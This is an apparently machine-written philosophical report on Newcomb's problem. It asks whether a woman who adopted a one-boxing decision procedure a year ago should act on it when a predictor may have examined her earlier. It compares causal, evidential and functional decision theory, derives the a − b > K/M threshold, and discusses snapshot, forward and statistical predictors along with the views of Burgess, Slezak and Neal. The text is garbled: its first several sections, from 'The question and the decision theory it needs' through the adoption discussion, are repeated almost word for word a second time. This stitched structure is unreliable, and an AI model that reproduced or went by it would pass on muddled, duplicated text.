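# Acting on a recently adopted decision procedure when a predictor may have examined you

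## The question and the decision theory it needs

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most of it deals with ordinary gambles, where the payoff depends on the choice and on luck. A smaller part, dating from the 1960s, deals with choices that someone else has predicted, where the prediction has already settled part of the payoff. The question in this report belongs to that smaller part, and one case is enough to illustrate it.

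A forty-year-old woman can take a small sure gain or leave it alone. A predictor (an agent or device that forecasts a person's choice in advance and sets the payoff based on the forecast) has given her a large prize if it expected her to leave the small gain alone. A year ago, after thinking about choices of this kind, she adopted a decision procedure (a way of turning beliefs and aims into a choice) under which she leaves it. Before that she would have taken it, and as a small child she had no view. The predictor examined her at some point in her life, but she does not know when. Her adoption period, the time she has held the new procedure, is one year out of forty, so the predictor may well have examined her when she would have chosen differently. Is it still rational for her to act on the procedure now?

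Philosophers have written a great deal about the choice she faces, and their work contains most of what is needed to answer the question, though they seem not to have posed it in quite this form.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version most people now discuss, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this except which forecast it made. M stands for the million and K for the thousand.

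| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The expected-payoff argument for one-boxing compares what usually happens to people who make each choice. The predictor almost certainly foresaw your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and the million if you take only the opaque box.

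The argument from dominance is that you should two-box because the predictor has already finished, and the million is either in the opaque box or not. In both columns of the table, two-boxing (the lower row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on letters that *Scientific American* readers had sent in response to an earlier column about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers, by contrast, lean slightly towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2%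 took one.

Many of the one-boxing readers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple. A two-boxer who accepts the dominance argument expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right.

Other letters described situations close to the forty-year-old's. Their writers said their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast before or after they started considering the problem. If the forecast came after, they would try to settle on one-boxing so that the predictor could detect this. If it came before, they would take both boxes, because their deliberation could not have affected the forecast. The woman in the running case does not know which case she is in.

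### Three theories of what to choose

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The chance of each outcome may depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. To apply this to the boxes, let p be your probability that the opaque box is full. Your act cannot change the contents, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. If p is 0.01, these values are $10,000 and $11,000; if p is 0.99, they are $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth K more at every value of p, which is the dominance argument in numerical form.

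The usual complaint about causal decision theory is that people who follow it end up poor. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) rejects this reply, but illustrates it by comparing the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green. Someone might gladly adopt that belief for a million dollars, but it would still be false.

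Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different rule. You should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything you know. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, writes the expected value of an act A as a sum over its possible outcomes, with each outcome's value weighted by its probability given that you do A:

EEU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × u(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

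On EDT, p is no longer a constant, because it depends on your choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose. If you one-box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you two-box, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So on EDT you one-box. EDT has the obvious attraction that the rational act is always the most desirable one available. According to a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT have to hold that rational people sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one was open to them.

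The standard objection is that an act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. In Nozick's example, which Gardner printed, a man knows that his father is one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career cannot change who his father was. Nozick saw the opaque box the same way, so he sided with dominance.

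Functional decision theory (FDT) is much more recent and was designed to one-box without giving the son bad advice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines it as choosing as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or accurately modelled. The paper explains the difference from CDT with a diagram of what depends on what. To evaluate one-boxing on CDT, you set the variable "my act" to one-boxing, work out everything causally downstream of it, and leave the rest alone. The contents of the box are not downstream, so they don't change. To evaluate it on FDT, you instead set the variable "what this procedure outputs, given these beliefs". Your act is downstream of that variable, and so is the prediction, because the predictor reached it by modelling the procedure. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value is again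 $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so FDT agrees with EDT.

The agreement ends with the gene, because a predictor works out what you will decide and a gene does not. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this for a parallel case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An FDT agent smokes in that case, because imagining a different output from her procedure gives her no reason to imagine a different lesion. By the same reasoning, the son should become an academic. Philosophers dispute whether this notion of dependence is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output.

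### How good the predictor has to be

The evidential calculation gives an exact condition for one-boxing, and it is far weaker than the talk of near-perfect predictors suggests. Let a be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that you one-box. Let b be the probability that it expected one-boxing, given that you two-box. One-boxing is then worth aM, and two-boxing is worth bM + K. One-boxing is better when

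aM > bM + K, that is, when a − b > K/M.

With the usual sums, K/M is 0.001, so your choice only has to make a difference of more than 0.001 to the probability of a favourable prediction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the same inequality from a formal causal model of the problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated it in terms of reliability. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing when the average of the predictor's reliability for people who take the thousand and its reliability for people who decline it exceeds (1 + K/M)/2, which is 0.5005.

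If a predictor is right 51% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value even with such a weak predictor because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain. Lewis, who favored two-boxing however reliable the predictor, argued that the disagreement between the two conceptions of rationality does not depend on extraordinary powers of prediction.

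On EDT, the choice depends on the difference a − b, which can be zero even when the predictor has a good overall record. Suppose 99 people in 100 in a town one-box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but a and b are both 1, so the difference is zero and on EDT you should take both boxes. Lewis's average is only 0.5 here, because the predictor is always right about those who decline the thousand and always wrong about those who take it. The forty-year-old should therefore be careful with a claim that "the predictor is nearly always right". She needs to know how far its forecast for her would track the choice she is about to make.

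The figure of 0.001 also assumes that value is proportional to money. For most people a second half-million is worth less than the first, which raises the ratio somewhat. If someone's circumstances made the thousand ten times as valuable relative to the million, the threshold would still be only about 0.01.

This is somewhat encouraging for the running case. Doubt about when the predictor looked will reduce the difference a − b, but it would have to reduce it a great deal to bring it down to one in a thousand. The size of the reduction depends largely on f, the probability that the examination came within the adoption period. That probability equals one fortieth only if the predictor was equally likely to look at any moment of her life so far. A causal decision theorist would not be persuaded by any of this, because on that theory a − b is the wrong quantity to use.

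### Influence that is not causal

None of the three theories requires us to accept causes that come after their effects. People who one-box often say their choice "influences" the contents of the box, and several of the readers whose letters Nozick answered went further and suggested that we might have to accept such causes.

Suppose the predictor examines you on Monday, fills the box or leaves it empty on Tuesday, and lets you choose on Wednesday. Nothing you do on Wednesday changes what happened on Monday or Tuesday. But the predictor studied your way of reasoning, which already existed on Monday. The prediction and your choice agree because both depend on that reasoning. If it were going to lead you to two-box on Wednesday, the predictor would have found something different on Monday.

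Yudkowsky and Soares compare the arrangement to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you know the other will display the same answer for that sum, although no signal has passed between them. An imperfect predictor is like a calculator that occasionally makes errors, which weakens the inference but doesn't eliminate it. This kind of dependence is called acausal influence, where a distant or past event varies with your choice through correlation or shared computation, although your choice does not cause it.

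Lewis pointed out that the problem would be the same if the forecast came at the same moment as the choice, or even after it, provided that the choice had no effect on the forecast. Putting the forecast first is one good way to ensure this. So a one-boxer who talks of influence is claiming that this kind of dependence gives her a reason to act, not that time runs backwards. Causal decision theorists accept the correlation but deny that it gives her a reason, just as the son's correlation with the gene gave him no reason.

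The explanation has a gap in the forty-year-old's case. It holds if the predictor examined her last spring, because then it studied the reasoning she is using now, and the two calculators are doing the same sum. But if it examined her at twenty-two, it studied a way of reasoning she has since given up. Its forecast might still match her present choice if it foresaw that she would change her mind, but it could not have reached that forecast just by reading off what she thought then.

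### Adopting, having been seen, and acting now

Three questions about her are easy to confuse. The first is whether she benefits from adopting a one-boxing procedure, the second is whether she benefits from having been seen to hold one, and the third is whether it is rational for her to act on it now, with the boxes in front of her.

Adopting a decision procedure happens at a particular time and can have ordinary causal effects. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions that are carried out automatically, with no chance of reconsideration. If such a person resolves to one-box before the predictor examines them, the resolution causes the predictor to fill the box. Every decision theory, including CDT, then approves of making the resolution. The dispute over Newcomb's problem doesn't arise here, because the person is giving up a thousand dollars to get a million.

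Sjölander makes the same separation formally. His model has an arrow to the prediction from a person's decision theory, but not from the act. He then asks which theory a policy-maker should want people to hold. A theory that leads to one-boxing brings a higher average payoff only if giving people that theory lowers the chance of an unfavourable prediction by more than K/M. If a person's theory has no effect on the prediction, CDT does better. The previous calculation used the same ratio, but compared it with how much the act tells you about the prediction rather than how much adopting the theory changes it. These can differ if, for example, a predictor examines everybody on their thirtieth birthday. Adopting the procedure at thirty-nine then changes nothing about the prediction, however much a person's eventual choice may reveal about what she was like at thirty.

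Whether the predictor saw the woman holding the procedure is a fact about the past, so she can no longer decide it. Two-boxers and one-boxers agree that having been seen holding it is good for her. If the predictor examined her last spring and took her procedure at face value, the million is in the box, and a causal decision theorist will advise her to take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Whether she could collect that much depends on whether the predictor only read the procedure she held at the time or worked out what she would eventually choose. The value of having been seen holding a procedure therefore does not by itself give her a reason to follow it.

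The three theories disagree about the remaining question, how to act now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though you had done so. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, resist this and accept that a rational person may want to be bound beforehand and free afterwards. I do not think either position settles the running case without further work.

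## The question and the decision theory it needs

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most of it deals with ordinary gambles, where the payoff depends on the choice and on luck. A smaller part, dating from the 1960s, deals with choices that somebody else has forecast, where the forecast has already settled part of the payoff. This report's question belongs to that smaller part, and one case is enough to explain it.

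A forty-year-old woman can take a small sure gain or leave it. A predictor (an agent or device that forecasts a person's choice before they make it and sets the payoff by the forecast) has given her a large prize if it expected her to leave the small gain. A year ago, after thinking about choices of this kind, she adopted a decision procedure (a way of turning beliefs and aims into a choice) under which she leaves it. Before that she would have taken it, and as a small child she had no view. The predictor examined her at some point in her life, but she does not know when. Her adoption period, the time she has held the new procedure, is one year out of forty, so the predictor may well have examined her when she would have chosen differently. Is it still rational for her to act on the procedure now?

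Philosophers don't seem to have asked the question in quite this form, but they have written a great deal about the choice she faces, and that literature contains most of what is needed to answer the question.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version most people now discuss, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this except which forecast it made. M stands for the million and K for the thousand.

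| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The expected-payoff argument for one-boxing, or taking only the opaque box, compares what usually happens to people who make each choice. If you take both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and you will almost certainly get $1,000. If you one-box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that, and you will almost certainly get $1 million.

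The argument from dominance starts from the fact that the predictor has finished its work, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. In both columns of the table, the lower row, two-boxing, is better by $1,000. One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, and the argument's conclusion is that you should two-box.

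*Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's comments on letters that *Scientific American* readers sent about an earlier column on the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters offering a resolution, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of them took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

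Many of the one-boxing readers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick answered that this was too simple. A two-boxer who accepts the dominance argument expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right.

Other letters discussed a predicament close to the forty-year-old's. Their writers said that their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast before or after they started considering the problem. If the forecast came after, they would try to settle on one-boxing so that the predictor could detect this. If it came before, they would take both boxes, because their deliberation could not have affected it. The woman in the running case does not know which position she is in.

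### Three theories of what to choose

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The chance of each outcome may depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. Let p be your probability that the opaque box is full. You can't change the contents now, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. If p is 0.01, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; if p is 0.99, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth K more at every value of p, which is the dominance argument in numerical form.

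The usual complaint about causal decision theory is that people who follow it end up poor. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky (2010), who rejects this reply, explains it in *Timeless Decision Theory* by comparing the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people to believe that the sky is green. Someone might gladly adopt that belief for a million dollars, but it would still be false.

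Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different rule. You should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything you know. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, writes the expected value of an act A as a sum over its possible outcomes, with each outcome's value weighted by its probability given that you do A:

EEU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × u(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

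On EDT, the probability that the opaque box is full depends on your choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose. If you one-box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you two-box, it is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So on EDT you one-box. This rule has an obvious attraction, since defenders of CDT, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, have to hold that rational people sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available.

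The standard objection is that an act can be evidence of an outcome without affecting it. In Nozick's example, which Gardner printed, a man knows that one of two men is his father, and that only the first carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he picks baseball to get the better news. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career cannot change who his father was. Nozick saw the opaque box the same way, and at the time he sided with dominance.

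Functional decision theory (FDT) is much more recent, and was designed to recommend one-boxing while still giving the son good advice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as the rule that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anything runs that procedure or accurately models it. The paper explains the difference from CDT with a diagram of what depends on what. To evaluate one-boxing on CDT, you set the variable "my act" to one-boxing, work out everything causally downstream of it, and keep the rest fixed, including the contents of the box. On FDT, you instead set the variable "what this procedure outputs, given these beliefs". Both your act and the prediction are downstream of that variable, because the predictor reached its prediction by modelling the procedure. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is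 again worth $990,000 in expectation and two-boxing $11,000, so FDT agrees with EDT.

The agreement ends with the gene, which, unlike a predictor, does not work out what you will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about a parallel case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Someone who follows FDT smokes in that case, because imagining a different output from her procedure gives her no reason to imagine a change in whether she has the lesion. By the same reasoning, the son should become an academic. Philosophers dispute whether the notion of dependence behind this reasoning is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output.

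### How good the predictor has to be

The evidential calculation gives an exact condition for one-boxing, and it is far weaker than the talk of near-perfect predictors suggests. Let a be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that you one-box. Let b be the probability that it expected one-boxing, given that you two-box. One-boxing is then worth aM, and two-boxing is worth bM + K. One-boxing is better when

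aM > bM + K, that is, when a − b > K/M.

With the usual sums, K/M is 0.001, so the calculation favours one-boxing when your choice makes a difference of more than 0.001 to the probability of a favourable prediction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the same inequality from a formal causal model of the problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated it in terms of the average of two reliabilities, the predictor's reliability for people who take the thousand and its reliability for people who decline it. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is K/M, which here gives a threshold of 0.5005.

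If a predictor is right 51% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. One-boxing is $19,000 better even though the predictor barely beats chance, because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain. Lewis argued that the dispute between the two conceptions of rationality therefore does not depend on extraordinary powers of prediction. He favored two-boxing however reliable the predictor was.

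On EDT, the choice depends on the difference a − b, which can be zero even when the predictor has a good overall record. Imagine a town where 99 people in 100 one-box, and a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but a and b are both 1, so the difference is zero and on EDT you should take both boxes. Lewis's average reveals the problem because it is only 0.5: the predictor is always right about people who one-box and always wrong about people who take both boxes. So even if the forty-year-old is told that the predictor is nearly always right, she still needs to know how closely its forecast for her would track the choice she is about to make.

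The figure of 0.001 also assumes that value is proportional to money. For most people, a second half-million is worth less than the first, which somewhat raises the value of the thousand relative to the million. If someone's circumstances made that relative value ten times as high, the threshold would be about 0.01, which is still low.

This is somewhat encouraging for the running case. Doubt about when the predictor looked will shrink the difference a − b, but it would have to fall a long way to reach one in a thousand. The size of the drop depends largely on f, the probability that the examination came within the adoption period. That probability equals one fortieth only if the predictor was equally likely to look at any moment of her life so far. None of this matters to a causal decision theorist, who thinks a − b is the wrong quantity to use.

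### Influence that is not causal

People who one-box often say that their choice "influences" the contents of the box. Several readers whose letters Nozick answered went further and suggested that we might have to accept causes that come after their effects, but none of the three theories requires this.

Suppose the predictor examines you on Monday, fills the box or leaves it empty on Tuesday, and lets you choose on Wednesday. Your choice can't change what happened on Monday or Tuesday. But your way of reasoning already existed on Monday, when the predictor studied it, and the forecast and the choice agree because both come from that reasoning. If it were going to lead you to take both boxes on Wednesday, the predictor would have found something different on Monday.

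Yudkowsky and Soares compare the arrangement to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If you enter 6288 + 1048 into one and it displays 7336, you know the other will display the same answer for that sum, although no signal has passed between them. An imperfect predictor is like a calculator that is occasionally wrong, which weakens the inference without destroying it. This kind of dependence is called acausal influence. A distant or past event varies with your choice through correlation or shared computation, but your choice does not cause it.

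Lewis pointed out that the forecast could come at the same time as the choice, or even after it, without changing the problem, provided that the choice has no effect on the forecast. Putting the forecast first is one good way to ensure that. So when a one-boxer talks of influence, she is claiming that this kind of dependence gives her a reason to act, not that time runs backwards. Causal decision theorists accept that the correlation exists but deny that it gives her such a reason, just as the son's correlation with the gene gave him none.

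The explanation works for the forty-year-old if the predictor examined her last spring, because it studied the reasoning she uses now, so its forecast and her choice come from the same calculation. It is incomplete if the predictor examined her at twenty-two, when she reasoned in a way she has since given up. The predictor might still have forecast her present choice correctly by foreseeing that she would change her mind, but it could not have done so just by reading off what she thought at the time.

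### Adopting the procedure, holding it when the predictor looked, and acting on it now

Three questions about her are easy to confuse. Does she benefit from adopting a one-boxing procedure? Does she benefit from having held one when the predictor examined her? Is it rational for her to act on it now, with the boxes in front of her?

Adopting a decision procedure happens at a particular time and can have ordinary causal effects. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions that are carried out automatically, with no chance to reconsider. If such a person resolves to one-box before the predictor examines them, the resolution causes the predictor to fill the box. Every decision theory, including CDT, recommends making that resolution, because it gains the person a million dollars at a cost of a thousand.

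Sjölander makes the same separation formally. His model has an arrow from a person's decision theory to the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction. He then asks which theory a policy-maker should want people to hold. A theory that leads to one-boxing has a higher average payoff than CDT only if giving people that theory lowers the chance of an unfavourable prediction by more than K/M. If a person's theory has no effect on the prediction, CDT does better. The evidential calculation uses the same ratio, but compares it with how much the act tells you about the prediction, rather than how much adopting the theory changes it. If a predictor examines everybody on their thirtieth birthday, adopting the procedure at thirty-nine doesn't change the prediction, even though a person's eventual choice may reveal a lot about what she was like at thirty.

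Whether she held the procedure when the predictor examined her is a fact about the past, so she can no longer decide it. Two-boxers and one-boxers agree that she would be lucky to have held it. If the predictor examined her last spring and took her procedure at face value, the million is in the box, and a causal decision theorist will advise her to take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. (Whether she could collect that much depends on whether the predictor only read the procedure she held at the time or worked out what she would eventually choose.) So the value of having held the procedure then does not by itself give her a reason to follow it today.

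The remaining question is how to act now, and the three theories disagree about it. Yudkowsky and Soares try to extend the case for adopting a procedure to acting on it. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, reject this and accept that a rational person may want to bind herself beforehand and break free afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when the predictor could already tell, at the examination, how the person would behave. It is weaker if she was examined at twenty-two, when she was inclined to take both boxes, unless the predictor foresaw the change.

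The forty-year-old's thirty-nine years with the old procedure are a reason against using the new one only so far as they make it likely that the predictor studied the old one. Nozick discusses a different use of time, in the case of a person who means to wait for a large reward, prefers a smaller one for a while as it comes close, and afterwards wishes she had not taken it. He suggests that the passing preference should give way because she holds it at a "nonrepresentative moment", while she holds the other most of the time. He offers this test as defeasible, and it concerns what a person wants, so it does not rule out a procedure because she has held it for only one year in forty. She has wanted the larger sum all along, and a year ago she changed her mind about how to get it. Similarly, somebody who learned last year that a familiar medicine was harmful would not keep taking it because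 she had trusted it for longer.

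## Find out what the predictor examined, and when

The forty-year-old used her old procedure for thirty-nine years, and how much that matters depends on how the predictor works. Most presentations of Newcomb's problem leave this out. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, held that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete, and that asking how the predictor makes its forecast gives a more complete argument. The question is especially important for the forty-year-old because two predictors with equally good records could make different predictions about someone who changed procedures at thirty-nine.

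### Three kinds of predictor

A snapshot predictor reads the procedure a person holds when it examines them and assumes that the procedure will not change. It left the opaque box empty if it examined her at twenty-two, when she would have taken both boxes, and put the million in if it examined her last spring, when she was a one-boxer. If it reads people accurately, the probability that the million is there equals f, the probability that the examination fell within her adoption period.

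With a snapshot predictor, f also limits how much she can learn from her choice today. She knows what she would have done at twenty-two, so if the predictor examined her then, the box is empty whatever she does now. If it examined her last spring, she can still learn something from her choice, because she may have adopted the procedure less fully than she believed, and the predictor may have noticed.

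A forward predictor works out how a person will develop and what she will do when she chooses. Suppose one examined her at twenty-two. It studied what would eventually change her mind, such as her curiosity about puzzles and the way she responds to arguments, and forecast that at forty she would leave the thousand. If it foresaw the conversion, its forecast is as good as one it made yesterday, and the fraction one fortieth is irrelevant. (Whether foreseeing a conversion involves running the procedure she converted to is a separate question.) But a forward predictor also foresees backsliding, so if she is going to take both boxes after all, it left the opaque box empty even if it examined her last spring, when she was a sincere one-boxer.

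Other predictors use records or group statistics (age, education, past choices) without examining anyone's decision procedure, and forecast that a person will do what people with her traits usually do. Adopting a new procedure affects such a forecast only by changing a trait the predictor measures. If it measured her height and place of birth, adopting the procedure made no difference, even if she had held it for forty years. If it examined her past choices in similar problems, those from the last year suggest she will one-box, and all the earlier ones suggest she will two-box.

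| | Forecast if it examined her at twenty-two | Forecast if it examined her last spring |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot predictor | She takes both boxes | She takes one box |
| Forward predictor | Whatever she will in fact do at forty, if it foresaw the change | Whatever she will in fact do at forty |
| Predictor using records or statistics | What people with her traits at twenty-two usually do | What people with her traits last spring usually do |

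A good record alone doesn't show whether a predictor is a snapshot predictor or a forward one. If hardly anyone changed procedures between examination and choice, both kinds will have been right about nearly everybody. Their predictions differ for people like her, and the record may include few of them.

### Before and after the predictor has its information

In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) treats the choice and the forecast as effects of a common cause, and divides the problem into two stages. The first stage lasts until the predictor has gained the information it will use. During that stage you can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess advises committing to one-boxing. In the second stage you no longer have that influence, and he thinks the evidence then supports taking both boxes.

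According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Burgess thinks the advice for the second stage has almost no practical importance, because decisions in the first stage determine nearly all of the money someone gets. In his view, someone who reaches the second stage without having committed herself has failed to prepare.

The forty-year-old's first stage ended when the predictor stopped gathering information about her, which may have been long before it filled the box or only just before. If the predictor interviewed her once, at twenty-two, the stage ended then, and she adopted her procedure seventeen years too late to influence the prediction. If it has kept a file on her and last added to it a month ago, she adopted the procedure eleven months before the stage ended, early enough to influence the prediction.

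She may also have done less than Burgess recommends. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz endorses committing yourself before the prediction, he means turning your future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box. She only adopted a way of reasoning, which she could still revise. A forward predictor would take that difference into account, but a snapshot predictor would overlook it.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, replied that the two-stage advice is a futile attempt to outwit the predictor. On his reading, Burgess wants the player to show the predictor one state of mind and then act from another. A reliable predictor would anticipate this, so we cannot assume that it based its prediction on an earlier brain state that does not govern the decision. Slezak compares the player to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees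 to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him that night.

Burgess has since denied that he recommends tricking anybody, or that he assumes the predictor cannot foresee how people will think in the second stage. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), he compares the case to the toxin puzzle, in which a person earns a prize for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not they then drink it. He argues that in both cases you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it.

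Much of this disagreement is about which predictor the player faces. Slezak is right about a forward predictor, because a player gains nothing by committing and then defecting if the predictor foresaw both steps. His objection fails against a snapshot predictor, which by definition relies on the player's earlier state. *Newcomb's problem* quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie on the ideal character for facing predictors who can be fooled. Such a player would look like a one-boxer, perhaps even start out intending to be one, and change his mind at the last minute. Slezak could rightly answer that a predictor so easily fooled is not the one in Newcomb's problem, but the forty-year-old has no guarantee of facing that one.

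Slezak also makes the stronger claim that, strictly, only the brain state at the moment of decision is relevant. He concludes that no ordinary causal account fits the predictor and that the problem has no right answer. (Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, also call the problem ill-formed, on different grounds.) Slezak's claim seems too strong for any predictor that is part of the physical world. Yesterday's air pressure is relevant to today's weather because one leads to the other, and in the same way an earlier state of mind can be good evidence of a later decision. How good it is depends on how much happened in between, and in her case the gap may be eighteen years.

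### A predictor that someone could build

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tries to describe Newcomb problems that could actually happen. Participants come to a facility and spend a short time in an examination room, where the predictor may record their height, weight and head size, or details of their brains if it can get these without affecting how they think. It may also know some of their history, such as their age, grades and birthplace. After the predictor sets the boxes, the participants move to a deliberation room, where they can use paper and pencil before choosing.

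In this facility, the examination comes shortly before the choice. If the forty-year-old had adopted her procedure a year before she arrived, she would have held it throughout the examination, and f would be 1. So adopting a procedure recently does not by itself make f small.

Neal allows the organisers to draw participants from a restricted group, such as people between fifteen and seventy-five, or people who have read a book on decision theory. The group must still include people who would choose each of the two options, and people inclined to think carefully. He also points out that the participants cannot all be perfectly rational, because they would then all choose alike and the predictor's task would be trivial. Much of the predictor's skill presumably lies in telling which decision method, rational or not, each person will use.

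He insists that the subject have ample time to think after the predictor has set the boxes. Earlier thinking might causally influence the forecast, and the contrast between causal and evidential decision theory depends on ruling that out. He therefore dismisses a laboratory version proposed by Slezak, in which scalp electrodes detect a decision about 400 milliseconds before the subject is conscious of making it and a computer fills the box in the interval. The subject would have no time to deliberate between the forecast and the choice.

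Participants who have time to think after the forecast may change their minds. Some philosophers hold that this deliberation only uncovers a view the participant already had. Neal rejects this as contrary to common sense, since people do reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion, as the forty-year-old does. He adds that examining a brain state would not be enough for highly reliable prediction. So if a predictor has an excellent record over gaps of many years, either it is doing more than examining brain states or the people it examined seldom changed their minds.

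Neal's buildable predictors rely on statistics. They sort people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. They learn how often people in each category one-box by staging fake Newcomb problems, which takes money and some dishonesty but no new technology. In one of his numerical examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in one where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and two-boxing for everyone else, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers.

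In the earlier notation, a is then about 0.73 and b about 0.11, so a − b is roughly 0.63, far above the threshold of 0.001. But these figures apply only to someone who doesn't know her own category, which is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. Her choice is then evidence of her category, and so of the forecast. If she knows both her category and how the predictor treats it, she can work out the probability that the box is full before she chooses. Her choice then gives no further evidence about the forecast, so a − b is zero, as it was in the town where the predictor forecast one-boxing for everybody.

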